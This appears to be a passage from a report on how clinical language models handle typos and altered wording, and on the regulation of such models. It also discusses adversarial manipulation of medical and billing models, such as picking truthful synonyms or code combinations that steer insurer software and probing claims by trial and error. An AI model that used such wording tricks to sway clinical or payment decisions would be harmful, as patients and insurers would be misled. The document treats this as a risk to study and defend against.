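In 2020 tests by Araujo and colleagues, keyboard errors reduced recall much more than precision. When the BlueBERT version pre-trained with clinical notes looked for disease names, its precision fell from 82.8% to 52.8% and its recall from 82.9% to 27.3%. This means it missed about 17% of disease mentions in the original text and 73% in the altered text. The test used research abstracts with very dense typos, so the losses would be smaller in real notes. The drop in recall still matters because missed diseases are harder for a person to correct than wrongly reported ones. A doctor reading a list of diagnoses can delete a wrong one, but nothing on the list shows that another is missing.

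A small relative drop in recall can also hide a large rise in wrongly deleted text. A general privacy filter from OpenAI found 72.1% of the identifying text in the hospital notes and 66.9% in the general-practice notes, a relative drop in recall of 7%. But the share of ordinary text it wrongly removed, including medical content, rose from 0.6% to 11.5%.

Accuracy can hide a failure on a rare but serious condition. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 notes mention a possible cancer, and that a model recognises 90 of them and labels 9,405 of the other 9,900 notes correctly. Its accuracy is 94.95%. If different wording makes it miss half of the 90, and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 94.5%. The relative drop is only about 0.5%, but the model now misses 55 possible cancers instead of 10.

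Similarly, MedDeID's recall of 98.9% on hospital notes is an average over categories with very different recall. The hospital-trained model found 99.9% of the text in dates, 94.7% in the names of healthcare organisations and 72.7% in patients' occupations. The occupation figure is based on only 31 items, and one of the two human annotators found even less. But an unusual occupation can identify someone in a small town.

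Errors also differ in severity. Zhou and colleagues had two physicians decide which dictation errors could plausibly affect a patient's care, billing or a lawsuit. Only 468 of the 8,161 errors in the unedited notes (5.7%) met that standard, but 64% of the notes contained at least one such error. In one case, the software reduced a list of four allergies to "yellow dye". A count of all errors would give this the same weight as a wrong preposition.

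Robustness should be reported separately for each patient group because their notes differ. Someone who mostly gets care in emergency departments will probably have more misspellings in their record than someone who has planned surgery, so a model that is sensitive to typos will work less well for that person. If a region's test set were 90% hospital notes and 10% general-practice notes, the hospital-trained MedDeID model would miss 13% of the identifying text in the general-practice notes, but its average recall would be 97.7%, only slightly below the 98.9% for hospital notes alone. The way patients describe their symptoms may matter too, since changes of tone alone altered some chatbots' triage advice.

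### Who might attack, and why

Many people have a reason to influence a medical payment, while few have a reason to make a model misread a patient's diagnosis. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) base their argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* mainly on the US system, where doctors and hospitals send insurers claims with a code for each diagnosis and service. Insurers increasingly use machine learning to approve or reject these claims. Doctors and hospitals want higher payments and insurers want lower ones, so each side has a motive to learn how the other's software behaves.

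Some of this already happens without any advanced technique. "Upcoding", for example, means billing for a more expensive service than the one provided. Other practices are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society, a US association of hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay, and to bill instead for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, and the change may help the patient get treatment, but it is still meant to change the insurer's decision.

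Text offers similar opportunities for manipulation as insurers start to ask for clinical notes as evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper mostly about medical images, suggests that someone could choose words that are each truthful but together lead to an unusually high payment.

The 2019 article describes an invented program that estimates a patient's risk of opioid abuse. The program rates the risk as high when a note describes a history of "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse", but low when the doctor writes "lumbago and chronic alcohol dependence" instead. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and uses such wording to get it approved. The example has the same problem as replacing "acute" with "severe". "Lumbago" is another word for low back pain, but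 doctors have long treated alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence as different diagnoses, so part of the change in the rating could be legitimate.

Drug companies might also have a motive. If regulators let an algorithm measure whether trial patients have improved, a company could alter the data collected after treatment.

### How likely attacks are

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no advanced attack in healthcare. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) wrote that attacks were "nowhere close" to being the biggest concern about medical machine learning, and ranked differences between the training data and real patients, bias, and overdiagnosis above them. Deliberate harm to patients also seemed unlikely, since people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and hardly anyone seemed motivated to do it.

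A practical objection is that attackers seldom have the access that the tests assume. Moradi and Samwald acknowledge that an attacker usually can't see a model's internals, which HotFlip needs. TextFooler doesn't need them, but it does need many confidence scores for the same text. A doctor who submits a claim gets at most an approval or a refusal, often much later. Finlayson reports that most clinicians feel they get no useful feedback from insurers.

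Spelling correction would also stop some attacks. About 90% of the corrections proposed by Workman and colleagues' program were right. In a separate test, a spelling checker greatly reduced TextBugger's success against commercial classifiers.

Human review also removes many errors. In the dictated notes, professional transcriptionists reduced the error rate from 7.4 to 0.4 per 100 words, and it was 0.3 after physicians reviewed and signed the notes.

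These objections apply strongly to the attack programs in earlier sections, but less to slow trial and error. A billing department handles thousands of similar claims, so staff can try a combination of codes, see whether the insurer pays, and reuse the combination if it does. They don't need confidence scores or a new search for each patient. According to Finlayson, US hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and some providers were already investing in software to optimise it.

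Spelling correction does not protect against "lumbago", which is a correctly spelled medical term. Correction can also introduce errors. In Workman and colleagues' study, about one in ten corrections was wrong, usually because the supposed misspelling was a different word or a misspelling of a different word. They did not measure how many misspellings the program missed.

Human review is also less thorough than it appears from the overall error rates. When physicians reviewed the transcriptionists' versions of their dictated notes before signing, the number of clinically significant errors fell only from 41 to 21. Of the signed notes, 42% still contained an error and 8% contained a clinically significant one. The physicians were checking their own dictation about their own patients, so someone checking a model's summary of a stranger's record would probably catch fewer errors.

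People may also defer to a computer's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists viewed mammograms together with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the rating was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study used images, so the size of the effect may differ for text, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a doctor will notice when altered wording has misled a model.

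Any weakness may also last a long time, because hospital software changes slowly. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that most US hospitals in 2013 still used diagnosis codes from 1978, although a revised edition had come out in 1990.

The 2019 article proposes a partial defence in which hospitals could store a digital fingerprint of each document or image when someone creates it, and later compare it with what the algorithm received. This would reveal later changes, but it would not help if the doctor chose the persuasive wording while writing the note, which is more likely for text.

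Ordinary variation is therefore a stronger reason to care about robustness than deliberate attacks, because it affects notes every day without anyone intending it. Adversarial tests are still useful for estimating how badly a model could do on unfamiliar text. Finlayson makes the same point, and adds that such attacks show when a model hasn't learned which changes shouldn't affect its output.

### What regulators require

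Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, which presumably include badly typed notes. Where appropriate, their developers must also take measures against adversarial examples. Each system's instructions for use must state its accuracy and how its developers measured it.

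Other articles address some of the problems above. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Software that only sorts research papers or removes names from notes may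 not count as high-risk.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers test on data that represent the intended patients, report results for relevant subgroups and plan how they will monitor performance after release. It also lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the security threats to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, and a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That exemption relies on the kind of human checking that the dictation and mammography studies found imperfect.

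Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's draft guidance sets a numerical limit on the drop in accuracy. A developer could therefore meet the requirement to state accuracy by reporting 85.6%, and would have to decide which alterations to test and how large a drop to accept. A single limit would be hard to set because the drop depends so much on the alteration. In tests of ClinicalBERT and BioBERT on MedNLI, the relative drop ranged from 4% for one repeated word to 25% for HotFlip's misspellings.

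Finlayson and colleagues argued against keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they are resilient enough, because waiting could deprive patients of useful tools for a long time. A more practical rule might require developers to test on a fixed set of realistic changes, such as common misspellings, abbreviations and notes from another hospital, and to publish the number of missed findings with and without those changes.
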